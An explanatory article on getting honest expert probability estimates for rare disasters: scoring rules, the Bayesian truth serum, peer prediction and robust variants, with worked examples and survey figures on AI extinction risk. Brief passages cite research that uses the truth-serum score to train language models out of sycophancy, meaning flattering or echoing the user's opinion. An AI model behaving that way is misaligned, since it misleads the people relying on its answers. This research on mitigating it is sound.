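# Eliciting honest expert risk estimates through second-order predictions and expertise weighting

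## Why honest risk estimates are hard to get, and what a second question adds

Governments, insurers and research bodies often want a probability for an event that has few or no precedents, such as a pandemic worse than any on record or the failure of a new kind of reactor. They have little past data to use, so they ask experts for estimates and usually report the median. Researchers call this expert elicitation. Some organisers also ask each expert to predict the other experts' answers. Economists and psychologists have proposed several uses for these predictions. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

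The second question is a substitute for something simpler, which is to wait and see who was right.

### Paying for accuracy

Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 20% chance of overflowing this winter. By spring everyone will know whether it did, so the organiser can pay her by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives her the highest expected payment if she reports her true probability. A common one uses the squared error. The outcome is 1 if the dam overflows and 0 if it does not, and the engineer receives 100 dollars minus 100 dollars times the square of the difference between her report and the outcome.

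| Her report | Payment if the dam overflows | Payment if it does not | Expected payment, given her belief of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 100.00 | 80.00 |
| 5% | 9.75 | 99.75 | 81.75 |
| 20% | 36.00 | 96.00 | 84.00 |
| 50% | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 |

An expert scored by squared error minimizes her expected error by reporting her true belief. If she believes the probability of an event is p and reports r, her expected squared error is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p). The term (r − p)² is the expected error that a false report adds, and it is zero only when r equals p.

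The same term also shows a weakness for rare events. Someone who believes 20% and reports zero gives up 4 dollars of expected pay, but someone who believes 1% and reports zero gives up only one cent. A logarithmic score penalises a reported zero far more heavily. As Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the result also assumes that the respondent cares about expected money and is indifferent to risk. The organiser doesn't have to check every forecast, though. In Lehmann's example, experts judge whether ten scientific studies would replicate. An honest forecast for a study remains the best one to give so long as there is some chance that the study will be repeated and the forecast scored.

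### When nobody can check, or nobody can collect

For the disasters that organisers most want to know about, this arrangement breaks down in three ways.

The outcome may come too late to reward respondents. Most people who estimate a risk for the year 2100 today won't live to see what happens, and a promise to pay their heirs gives them little reason to answer honestly.

The outcome may never be observable. In Lehmann's example, experts advising on policy predict what will happen if a government acts and what will happen if it doesn't. The government does one or the other, so nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

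The disaster may also make the reward worthless. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay at the quarter's end, which a bankrupt firm could not do. Under the squared-error payments, a respondent who believes the probability is 20% and says so expects 0.8 × 96, or 76.80 dollars, because she would never receive the 36 dollars due after a bankruptcy. If she reports zero, she expects 0.8 × 100, or 80 dollars. Reporting zero gives her the higher expected payment whatever she believes, because she is paid only if the firm survives, and in that case zero is the perfect forecast. Lehmann's other example is a policy-maker who wants the probability that a pandemic will cause a major catastrophe. Experts have little reason to care about money they would receive after the catastrophe.

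Paying experts for accuracy is worse than not paying them if the disaster would wipe out the reward, because the payment then pushes every estimate down towards zero. If the outcome is only late or hidden, the expert has no financial reason to give one estimate rather than another.

### One number, three possible faults

Most organisers therefore just ask, and pay a flat fee or nothing. Lehmann calls this introspection. Suppose an expert answers 2% when 10% would have been the better estimate. The organiser can't tell from the answer why it is too low. The expert may believe 10% but write 2% to avoid alarming anyone, which is dishonesty. She may have spent a minute on the question when a day's work would have led her to 10%, which is lack of effort. Lehmann observes that this is rational under a flat fee, because working out an answer takes effort and brings no extra reward. Or she may have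 done the day's work, reported exactly what she concluded, and been wrong.

Surveys of AI researchers show how much estimates of AI risk can depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four such surveys since 2016, and its methods *FAQ* mentions a payment of 50 dollars for taking part. In the 2023 edition, 2,778 researchers replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes three wordings of the question about extinction, which were assigned at random. The general wording asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 people gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5%. A wording that named human inability to control AI as the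 cause produced a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, although every catastrophe that fits this wording also fits the general one, so it cannot be more likely. Wording made a much larger difference to forecast dates. The group's forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave even odds that they could do every occupation only by 2116.

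AI Impacts gathered answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general wording, and the dates 2042 and 2098. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. It is unclear how much of that spread comes from carelessness. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey, and in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* he doubts that most respondents perform a careful risk analysis. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly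 six orders of magnitude lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that a person who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. That is a fair answer to the charge that people misuse small numbers, but it doesn't show how much thought respondents who typed 5 gave to the risk. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will outdo people at every task, and 44% chose "not much". That answer is too vague for schemes that use second-order predictions, which need a number to compare with what the colleagues actually said.

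### Why one's own view changes the forecast of other people's

When the truth isn't available, respondents' answers can be compared with each other immediately. A crude way to do this is to pay people for agreeing. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a picture-labelling game in which two players earn a reward when their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that her partner will does better to type "lynx". Paying for agreement therefore rewards people for guessing the majority answer, and the organiser loses the specialist knowledge he wanted from an expert.

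A better scheme has to separate what an expert knows from what she thinks everyone will say. A second-order prediction, which some papers call a meta-prediction, is a respondent's prediction of how the other respondents will answer. It is easy to mistake for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, made this mistake in a report and later corrected it, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected text, the average expert predicts that 23% of the panelists will say, by 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress fits best. The 23% is a predicted share of the panel, and the probability of rapid progress could be higher or lower.

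Explaining why such predictions carry information requires two more terms. A private signal is information that one respondent has and that not all the others share, such as an unpublished test result or years spent with a particular machine. A common prior is the assumption that all respondents would hold the same beliefs before receiving their private signals, so any disagreement comes from the signals.

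Suppose a group of experts is judging a technology that they initially consider equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each has looked at some evidence of her own, and 70% of them will have found something worrying if the technology is dangerous, compared with 30% if it is safe. An expert who has found something worrying raises her probability of danger from 50% to 70%. She now sees a 70% chance that 70% of her colleagues are worried and a 30% chance that 30% are, so she expects 58% of them to be worried (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An expert whose evidence was reassuring lowers her probability of danger to 30% and expects 42% to be worried (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3). Their predictions about their colleagues differ by 16 points, even though they started with the same beliefs and have never spoken to each other.

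Every scheme built on second-order predictions exploits this fact, which doesn't require anybody to think that she is in the majority. If we change the prior probability of danger to only 10%, the worried expert expects to be in the minority, with about 38% of the others sharing her worry, but the reassured expert expects only about 32% of the others to be worried. This differs from the false-consensus effect, the bias by which people wrongly take their own opinion to be the common one. The worried expert's evidence is a small sample of the available evidence, so she is right to use it to estimate what others have seen.

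That calculation depends heavily on the common prior. Without it, an expert may predict many worried colleagues because she is gloomier by temperament, or few because she considers the rest of her field complacent. Organisers can then no longer infer from her prediction what evidence she has seen. A common prior is a strong assumption for the subjects where organisers most want to use these schemes. AI researchers who publish at the same conferences read many of the same papers, and it seems unlikely that private evidence alone could spread their estimates from 1% to 25%.

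### Three uses for the second answer

Organisers can use second-order predictions to set people's payments, to correct the group's estimate, or to decide whose estimate should count for more. The literature sometimes conflates these three uses.

Payment is meant to influence the answers people give. The organiser compares each answer with the other answers and with the respondents' predictions, so he can pay the same day, without waiting for a catastrophe that might make the money worthless. But these schemes give a weaker guarantee than the squared-error rule, under which an expert does best to be honest whatever her colleagues write. They usually offer only a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty is each respondent's best choice if the others are honest. Lehmann warns that respondents can collude to raise their rewards, and he advises against such schemes wherever the truth can be checked.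 Besides discouraging dishonesty, payment may encourage careful work if that leads to a higher score, but respondents have to understand the connection. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that they can't yet be recommended for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. He mainly blames formulas that are too complicated to explain to respondents. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards a group of forecasters for coming close to another group's median forecast, is among the easier mechanisms to explain.

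The organiser applies correction after collecting the answers, and it requires no payment. In the example with even odds, suppose that the technology really is dangerous. Then 70% of the experts report worry, but the average prediction across all the experts, worried and reassured, is only about 53%. Worry being more common than predicted is evidence of danger, so the organiser can raise the group's estimate of the risk. This method corrects honest error, especially when most respondents rely on the same familiar information and a few know something more. It does not correct for lying, because it treats every answer as an honest belief.

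Expertise weighting assumes that a person who can predict her colleagues' answers, including their mistakes, probably knows what they know and more. The organiser therefore gives her a larger expertise weight, which is her share of influence in the combined estimate. This can limit the damage from careless respondents if they also predict others' answers poorly. It does not protect against a well-informed respondent who predicts her colleagues accurately but lies about her own view. She would get more influence than an honest colleague who knows less.

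The standard model doesn't cover that respondent. Lehmann assumes, as does the theory he surveys, that respondents gain only from the organiser's reward and don't care how the organiser uses the information. He sets aside the adviser with political convictions who shades her answer to steer the decision, and says that such cases need different mechanisms. An expert whose employer sells the technology under assessment is in much the same position. She has a stake, something to gain or lose from the answer apart from the survey's reward, and the payment for honesty has to outweigh it.

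## The Bayesian truth serum: rewarding answers more common than predicted

Prelec built his 2004 scheme for respondents who have no such stake and want only to maximise their score. It works for any multiple-choice question, and the organiser doesn't have to know the truth or the common prior. A related method, peer prediction, requires the organiser to know the prior. In *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) credit Prelec with first relaxing that requirement.

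### Two questions and two scores

Each respondent chooses one answer and predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer. From her choice the organiser calculates an information score:

information score = ln(actual share of her answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

The natural logarithm, ln, is positive when the ratio is above 1 and negative when it is below 1. If 40% of people give an answer that they expected 20% to give, everyone who gave it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two percentages are swapped, each scores about −0.69. To find the geometric mean, the organiser averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back into a percentage. The geometric mean is slightly lower than the ordinary average whenever predictions differ.

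From her prediction he calculates a prediction score:

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share)

A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. This is a proper scoring rule in which the survey result takes the place of the flood or the accident, so her best prediction is the share she really expects. The organiser then adds the two scores:

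total score = information score + α × prediction score

He chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the prediction counts. In a very large survey, one person's reports hardly change the shares or the averages. She can therefore choose her answer to maximise the information score and her prediction to maximise the prediction score. The value of α doesn't affect which answer scores highest.

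The weight α on the prediction score affects the organiser's budget. Averaged over all respondents, the information score is the sum over answers of actual share × ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predictions). The average prediction score is the same sum with its sign reversed, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms. With α = 1 the two cancel, so whatever some respondents gain, the others lose. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) use the score to train language models not to flatter their users, and note in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the two cancel for every possible set of reports, honest or not. With α below 1, the organiser pays out money on balance.

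To turn scores into money, he sets a price per point and can add a fixed fee so that low scorers don't owe him anything. He also has to refuse predictions of 0% and 100%. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, point out that these predictions leave the score with no lower limit.

Few respondents ever see these formulas. *Game of Duels*, by Cvitanic, Prelec and colleagues, describes the usual procedure, in which the organiser tells people that he will pay them by the Bayesian truth serum and that truthful answers earn the most (an honesty claim), but doesn't explain the formula. Prelec calls this the "intimidation" method in his 2019 lecture slides, *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*.

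### The accident question

Suppose an organiser asks the staff of a large company whether a serious accident is more than 5% likely. The world is either risky or safe, and beforehand everyone considers the two equally likely. In a risky world 60% of staff privately think the answer is yes, and in a safe world 20% do. Each member of staff knows these figures and her own opinion, but not which world she is in.

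Her opinion is evidence about that, just as the experts' opinions were when they judged a technology. The table gives the beliefs of someone who thinks yes (a yes-thinker) and someone who thinks no.

| | A yes-thinker | A no-thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the risky world | 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75% | 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33% |
| Expected share of yes answers | 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% | 0.33 × 60% + 0.67 × 20% = 33% |

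If everyone is honest, yes-thinkers predict that 50% of staff will answer yes, and no-thinkers predict 33%. In the risky world, 60% of staff are yes-thinkers, so the geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 0.5^0.6 × 0.333^0.4, or 42.5%. The same calculation gives the other averages, and the information scores follow.

| | Risky world | Safe world |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of yes | 60% | 20% |
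| Geometric mean of predictions for yes | 42.5% | 36.1% |
| Information score for answering yes | ln(0.600 / 0.425) = 0.345 | ln(0.200 / 0.361) = −0.592 |
| Actual share of no | 40% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for no | 56.1% | 62.9% |
| Information score for answering no | ln(0.400 / 0.561) = −0.338 | ln(0.800 / 0.629) = 0.240 |

The answer "yes" is more common than predicted in the risky world, and "no" is more common than predicted in the safe world. A staff member doesn't know which world she is in, so she weights each column by the probability she gives that world.

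| | Expected score for answering yes | Expected score for answering no | Margin for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-thinker | 0.75 × 0.345 − 0.25 × 0.592 = 0.11 | −0.75 × 0.338 + 0.25 × 0.240 = −0.19 | 0.30 |
| A no-thinker | 0.33 × 0.345 − 0.67 × 0.592 = −0.28 | −0.33 × 0.338 + 0.67 × 0.240 = 0.05 | 0.33 |

Both do best to tell the truth. At 100 dollars a point, a yes-thinker who lies gives up about 30 dollars of expected pay, so lying would still be worthwhile if she valued its outside benefits at more than that. She also has no reason to misstate her prediction. Her expected prediction score is −0.06 if she predicts 50%, but falls to −0.08 if she assumes the risky world is the real one and predicts 60%.

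With α = 1, the total scores in the risky world are 0.32 for everyone who answered yes and −0.49 for everyone who answered no. With sixty yes answers and forty no answers, these scores sum to zero, apart from rounding. The gap of 0.81 between the two totals is the logarithm of the ratio of 75% to 33%, the probabilities that yes-thinkers and no-thinkers gave to the risky world. Prelec states the general result that, when everyone is honest, a respondent's total score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual state of affairs, plus a constant that is the same for everybody. The organiser can therefore rank respondents by the probability they gave to the truth without knowing it himself. Cvitanic and colleagues add that this ranking is exact only in an infinitely large group.

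### Why the truth pays even for a minority

Prelec argues that people should not hide unusual opinions, and his argument relies on how people's opinions shift their predictions. A yes-thinker expects 50% of her colleagues to say yes. She also knows that the no-thinkers among them will predict only 33%, so she expects the average prediction to fall short of the real share of yes answers. A no-thinker reasons the same way about no. Each thinks the other side underestimates how common her own opinion is, though only one of them will turn out to be right.

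Honesty also gives a higher expected score to someone who expects to be in the minority. If everyone initially considers the risky world only 10% likely, a yes-thinker raises that to 25% and expects 30% of staff to agree with her, while no-thinkers predict that only 22% will say yes. Her expected information score is 0.08 if she answers yes and −0.11 if she answers no. She thinks the safe world is three times as likely as the risky one, and in the safe world her yes would score −0.16. Yes is still her better answer because it would score 0.82 in the risky world, where far more people would say yes than anyone had predicted.

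Another way to calculate the margin shows why honesty is the better strategy in general. At even odds, a yes-thinker gives the risky world a probability of 75%, and a no-thinker gives it 33%. Relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.333) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.667), or 0.363, for these beliefs. The two differ much less about how a randomly chosen colleague will answer. They put the probability of a yes at 50% and 33%, so the relative entropy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.333) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.667), or 0.059. The yes-thinker's margin is the difference between the two relative entropies, 0.363 − 0.059 = 0.304.

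Under Prelec's assumptions, the margin for the truth always equals this difference. It can't be negative, because a colleague's answer is only imperfect evidence of which world is real, and two people can't disagree more about that answer than about which world is real. But the margin can be tiny, giving people little reason to be honest, when their opinions depend only slightly on the facts. If 45% of staff think yes in the risky world and 35% in the safe one, the margin for someone who thinks yes drops from 0.30 to 0.02, or two dollars at 100 dollars a point.

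The margin disappears when respondents already know how the answers will divide. If the company had run the same survey last week and published the result, everyone would predict the correct share. Both answers would then score ln 1, which is zero, and nobody would lose anything by lying. Repeating a survey and publishing the results of each round therefore probably weakens the incentive to answer honestly in the next one.

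### What the guarantee depends on

#### A very large group

Prelec proved his theorem for infinitely many respondents, and it also holds for large enough finite groups. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which it fails. Each person receives a high or a low signal. The probability of a high signal is 80% in one state, which itself has a probability of 70%, and 10% in the other. Someone with a high signal expects 76% of the others to have one too. Her expected total score is −0.450 if she reports her signal honestly and 0.298 if she lies.

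The cause is how the organiser must calculate shares in a small group. He leaves out the person he is scoring and one colleague, which leaves one real answer, and adds one imaginary answer of each kind to avoid shares of zero. The share of high answers can then be only 33%, when the prediction is 34%, or 67%, when the prediction is 76%. A high answer therefore never looks more common than predicted. In a very large group with the same beliefs, honest answers score best.

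The group size needed depends on the common prior, which the organiser doesn't know, so he can't tell in advance how many experts are enough. Researchers have since designed versions of the Bayesian truth serum for small panels.

Because the score uses a geometric mean of predictions, a single extreme prediction can also distort scores in groups of moderate size. Suppose that 100 staff answer the accident question and one person who answers no predicts a yes share of one in a million instead of 33%. This raises the score of everyone who answered yes by about 0.13, which is large compared with a margin of 0.30. The person's own prediction score would fall sharply, so they have no financial reason to do this, but a careless person might.

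#### A common prior

In the accident example, all staff start from even odds and know that their colleagues do too. Suppose one of them is more optimistic and starts with only a 25% probability of the risky world. She then forms the opinion that the answer is yes, which raises her probability of the risky world to 50%. Her colleagues' answers and predictions don't change, so neither do the scores in each world. An honest yes now has an expected score of −0.12 and a false no has −0.05, so she can expect a higher score if she lies.

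The break-even point in this example is about 55%, and it depends on the beliefs of the expert's colleagues. If she gives the risky world a higher probability than that, she maximizes her expected score by answering yes. Otherwise she does better to answer no, whatever she thinks about the 5% line in the question. When all the experts share a common prior, those who believe the answer is yes are above the break-even point and those who believe it is no are below it, so honest answers have the highest expected score. The scheme can't guarantee this for an expert whose starting assumptions differ from her colleagues'.

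#### The same opinion, the same beliefs

Prelec's model matches each private signal to exactly one answer, so everyone who thinks yes has the same beliefs about the world and about the other respondents. This doesn't hold for a question with a threshold. An engineer who puts the chance of an accident at 6% and one who puts it at 60% may both think yes, but they probably have very different ideas about what their colleagues believe. The engineer at 6% has far more in common with a colleague at 4%, who thinks no. If these two give almost the same probability to the risky world, the same answer usually earns both of them the higher expected score, so one of them has a reason to lie.

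The organiser could offer more answers, such as "below 1%" and "1% to 5%", so that people who choose the same answer think more alike. But each respondent then has to predict the share of people who will choose each answer, which makes the prediction question harder, as Witkowski and Parkes note.

#### Everyone else honest

Whether honesty still pays when some of the others are dishonest depends mainly on who knows about it.

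Suppose that half of the staff always answer no, whatever they think, and that everybody takes this into account when predicting. A yes-thinker then predicts 25% yes answers instead of 50%, and a no-thinker predicts 17% instead of 33%. Actual and predicted shares of yes fall by the same factor, so an honest yes still gives a yes-thinker an expected score of 0.11, compared with −0.06 for a false no. The advantage of answering honestly shrinks from 0.30 to 0.17. This agrees with a theorem by Mytsyk and colleagues about language models that repeat the user's opinion. They show that in a large group, an honest answer scores higher than a sycophantic one even if any given fraction of the group is sycophantic.

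Now suppose that only one yes-thinker knows about the habitual no-sayers, and everyone else predicts as if all answers were honest. Yes is then less common than predicted in both worlds. In the risky world 30% of staff say yes and the average prediction is 42.5%, while in the safe world the figures are 10% and 36%. The informed yes-thinker expects a score of −0.58 for telling the truth and 0.26 for lying. The scheme can therefore cope with dishonesty that respondents foresee, but it rewards lying when most of them overlook it.

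### Equilibria in which nobody tells the truth

A group of rational people can also settle on dishonest answers and stay there. Suppose every member of staff tosses a coin to choose her answer, and everyone knows this. Half say yes, everyone predicts 50%, and all scores are zero. If one of them answers honestly instead, she still scores zero, because neither answer is more common than predicted. She therefore has no incentive to be honest, and the organiser learns nothing from the answers.

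In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove that such uninformative equilibria exist under very general conditions, for example whenever respondents choose from a finite list of reports. They knew of no published scheme without such equilibria.

If α is 1, honest staff are no better off than coin-tossers because both average a total score of zero, and tossing a coin takes less work than thinking about accidents. The information score alone favours honesty, averaging 0.07 for honest staff and zero for coin-tossers. Mytsyk and colleagues prove more generally that a large group can't raise its information score above the honest level by agreeing in advance on another rule for everyone to follow. An organiser could therefore set α at one half, which would give honest staff an average total of 0.04, but he would have to fund this small reward himself.

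Prelec describes honesty as the unique strict equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who alone changes her behaviour does worse. This requirement excludes the coin-tossers, who are indifferent between the two answers, but Prelec acknowledges that it doesn't exclude people who swap labels.

Suppose all staff agree to write "no" when they think yes and "yes" when they think no, and adjust their predictions to match. The yes and no shares swap, as do the average predictions, so everyone earns exactly what she would have earned by being honest. A yes-thinker who alone breaks the agreement and tells the truth loses 0.30. The organiser sees 40% yes answers in the risky world and 80% in the safe one. If he takes these at face value, he will be more worried in the safe world than in the risky one.

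No change to the formula can remove this possibility. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that an organiser who doesn't know the common prior can't make honesty pay strictly more than every relabelling in every setting. When staff swap labels, their reports look exactly like honest reports from a second company, where 40% of staff really do think yes in one world and 80% in the other. If a scheme always paid honest staff more than relabellers, the first company's staff would earn more from their own honest reports than from copying the second company's, and the second company's staff would earn more from theirs than from copying the first's. This is impossible, because each set of reports would have to earn more than the other.

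Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) adds that people have nothing to gain from it, and that an organiser could discover the swap by comparing the reports with those of a few trusted people. Staff who have heard only the claim about honesty and never seen the formula would also struggle to work out that a swap is safe. Carelessness seems the likelier danger, because people can answer without thinking even if they haven't coordinated.

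Kong and Schoenebeck designed a modified scheme to address this problem. They pay each person for agreeing with others but cut everyone's pay when the group as a whole shows too little disagreement. People who collude know each other's strategies and have an incentive to agree, which lowers everyone's pay. Honest reporting earns everyone strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all follow the same rule, except those in which everyone relabels the answers in the same way. The result still requires a common prior.

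### Why every scheme needs some assumption about beliefs

Waggoner and Chen proved that schemes that base payments only on what respondents report cannot do without such assumptions. None has an equilibrium in which honesty is strictly best whatever the respondents know.

The proof uses one well-informed expert. Suppose only one inspector has read a report that settles whether the plant is risky or safe, and her colleagues know nothing that would help them tell. Her colleagues behave the same way in either case, so her expected payment for each answer, yes or no, is also the same in either case. If one answer pays more, she should give it whether the plant is risky or safe, which means lying in one of the two cases. The organiser can at best make her indifferent between the answers, which a flat fee would do more cheaply.

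Prelec's scheme avoids this result by restricting what people may know. It assumes that everyone draws an opinion from the same pool, with 60% yes in one world and 20% in the other, so people can infer something about their colleagues' answers from their own opinions. The inspector's report gives her no such information. If some of her colleagues had seen parts of it, or had noticed the same faults themselves, their answers would differ between the two worlds, and her payment could too.

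## Versions for small panels, and simpler bets

A panel on a rare disaster may have only a dozen members, so its organiser can't rely on a theorem about very large groups. The organiser would also struggle to explain a sum of logarithms to the experts it is meant to motivate. Researchers have proposed many schemes that ease one problem or the other, but each has a drawback, such as requiring the organiser to know more, ask a simpler question or ask an extra one.

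### Peer prediction: the organiser makes the prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed a scheme for product reviews and academic refereeing in which each respondent gives only her answer and makes no prediction. The organiser picks one of her colleagues and works out how an honest person with her answer would forecast that colleague's answer. He then pays her as if she had made the forecast herself, using a proper scoring rule to score it against the colleague's actual answer.

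In the accident example, experts who think the answer is yes expect a colleague to say yes with 50% probability, while those who think it is no put that probability at 33%. An organiser who knows this can convert each expert's answer into the matching forecast and pay by the squared-error rule, up to 100 dollars.

| Her answer | Forecast entered for her | Payment if the colleague says yes | Payment if the colleague says no | What a yes-thinker expects | What a no-thinker expects |
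|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| No | 33% | 55.56 | 88.89 | 72.22 | 77.78 |

Both do best by being honest, but a lie costs either of them only 2.78 dollars, which is 100 dollars times the squared gap between the two forecasts. The organiser can scale all the payments and subtract a fixed sum without changing which answer is best. Miller and colleagues suggest using these adjustments to reward effort as well.

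Their example shows how peer prediction differs from paying for agreement. A product is equally likely to be good or poor, and 85% of buyers have a good experience with a good product, compared with 45% with a poor one. A buyer who has had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so she would hide her complaint if the organiser paid for agreement. Under the logarithmic version of peer prediction, her expected score is higher if she reports it (−0.69) than if she hides it (−0.75).

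The scheme works for small panels, but the organiser must know the common prior. Suppose he assumes even odds when the staff actually started from a 10% chance of the risky world. Yes-thinkers then expect 30% of colleagues to say yes, and no-thinkers expect 22%. The scheme treats a no as a prediction of 33% and a yes as a prediction of 50%. Both groups' expectations are closer to 33%, so everyone does best to answer no. A yes-thinker expects $78.89 for answering no, compared with $75 for answering truthfully. The organiser would see a unanimous no and couldn't tell that his own mistake had caused it.

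### The robust version: three people and a yes or no

Witkowski and Parkes removed the need to know the prior with their robust Bayesian truth serum, which works with as few as three people. The organiser asks the same two questions as Prelec. The method applies only to questions with two possible answers.

Call three of the respondents Ana, Ben and Carla. To score Ana, the organiser takes Ben's prediction and moves it up if Ana answered yes or down if she answered no. He then uses the squared-error rule to test both this shifted forecast and Ana's own prediction against Carla's answer:

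shift = Ben's prediction, or 1 minus Ben's prediction, whichever is smaller

shifted forecast = Ben's prediction + shift if Ana says yes, or − shift if she says no

Ana's score = [1 − (Carla's answer − shifted forecast)²] + [1 − (Carla's answer − Ana's prediction)²]

Carla's answer counts as 1 if it is "high" and 0 if it is "low". Witkowski and Parkes work through the three-person case in which the original scheme rewards lying. In that case, people with a high signal predict 76.4% high answers and people with a low signal predict 33.9%. Suppose Ana and Carla have high signals, Ben has a low one, and all three are honest. Ana's "high" raises Ben's forecast from 33.9% to 67.8%. Because Carla answered "high", the shifted forecast earns 1 − 0.322², or 0.896. Ana's own prediction earns 1 − 0.236², or 0.944, so her total is 1.84 out of a possible 2. If she had answered "low", Ben's forecast would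 have dropped to zero and her total would have been 0.944. Averaged over everything Ben and Carla might say, Ana expects the shifted forecast to earn 0.79 if she answers honestly and 0.66 if she lies.

Under the squared-error rule, Ana wants the shifted forecast to be as close as possible to her own belief about Carla. If she knew Ben had a low signal, she would combine it with her own high one and give Carla a 66.4% chance of a high answer. An upward shift brings Ben's forecast to 67.8%, and a downward shift takes it to zero. If she knew Ben had a high signal, her belief would be 79.5%. His prediction of 76.4% would then move up to 100% or down to 52.8%, and 100% is still closer. Ana's belief is always above Ben's prediction when her signal is high and below it when her signal is low, so an honest answer shifts the forecast in the direction of her belief. This method wouldn't work with the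 logarithmic rule, which doesn't always favour the closer forecast.

Scores never fall below zero, so nobody can owe money, and predictions of 0% or 100% cause no trouble. With four or more people, the organiser can also fix the total cost in advance by leaving one randomly chosen person out of the scoring and paying that person whatever remains of the budget.

The respondents still need a common prior. In the accident example, the optimist who thinks yes started with a 25% chance of the risky world and now puts it at 50%, where her colleagues began. After allowing for Ben's answer, she expects what Ben predicts. Shifting his prediction up or down would therefore miss her belief by the same distance, so she is indifferent between answering yes and no. A colleague who started at 20% and also thinks yes would do better to lie and answer no.

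### More than two answers

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the robust version to questions with more than two answers. Respondents choose an answer and predict the share of each, and the organiser pays for the two reports separately. The extension requires an additional assumption, called self-predicting: people who observed something must think it more likely that others observed it than people who observed something else do. A diner who waited an hour for her meal may believe that most customers eat sooner, but she must consider long waits more likely than a diner who ate at once does. The assumption can fail when people use different scales, for example if one expert calls a risk "moderate" and another calls the same risk "high".

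Radanovic and Faltings also prove that the prediction question is necessary in this setting. If the organiser doesn't know the prior and collects only answers, no payment rule makes honesty an equilibrium for every set of beliefs that meets the assumption. If everyone considers her own answer the most common one, which is a stronger assumption, the organiser can pay experts for agreeing with each other. But someone with an unusual view of a catastrophic risk is unlikely to think her answer is the most common.

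An organiser who can publish earlier answers does not need to ask experts for predictions. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) describes a scheme that compares each answer with one colleague's answer and with the published distribution of past answers. Suppose 60% of earlier respondents put a risk below 1%, 30% put it between 1% and 10%, and 10% put it higher. An expert whose own research points to the top range now thinks a colleague will choose the three ranges with probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20%. If the organiser paid 10 dollars for any match, she would expect 4.50 dollars from choosing the lowest range and only 2 dollars from answering honestly. If the organiser instead divides the 10 dollars by the published share of the matched answer, a match in the top range pays 100 dollars. Her expected payments are then 7.50, 11.67 and 20 dollars, from the lowest range to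 the highest. Her honest answer pays most because its probability has risen by the largest factor over its published share. Experts may update their beliefs differently, but they must start from a common prior close to the published shares.

Radanovic and Faltings's *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014) presents a scheme for small panels that doesn't need the self-predicting assumption. Lehmann calls it the divergence-based truth serum and explains that it penalises respondents whose answer is inconsistent with their prediction of other people's answers. In the accident survey, a yes-thinker who answers no but honestly predicts 50% gives an inconsistent pair, because honest no-thinkers predict 33%. The organiser can detect this without knowing the prior by comparing her prediction with those of other people who answered no. She could hide the lie by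 predicting 33% as well, but that prediction would earn less. Lehmann lists the scheme as needing no common prior, but the comparison can only work if people who honestly give the same answer also make similar predictions, and experts with very different starting assumptions may not.

### Choice-matching

Cvitanić, Prelec and two co-authors proposed choice-matching in 2019. It replaces the formula for scoring the answer with a rule respondents can understand. According to Lehmann, the organiser asks one question he can't check and one he can, and scores everyone on the second with a proper scoring rule. Each person then receives a weighted sum of her own score and the average score of those who gave the same answer as she did to the first question. The checkable question may ask for a second-order prediction or concern an event in the near future.

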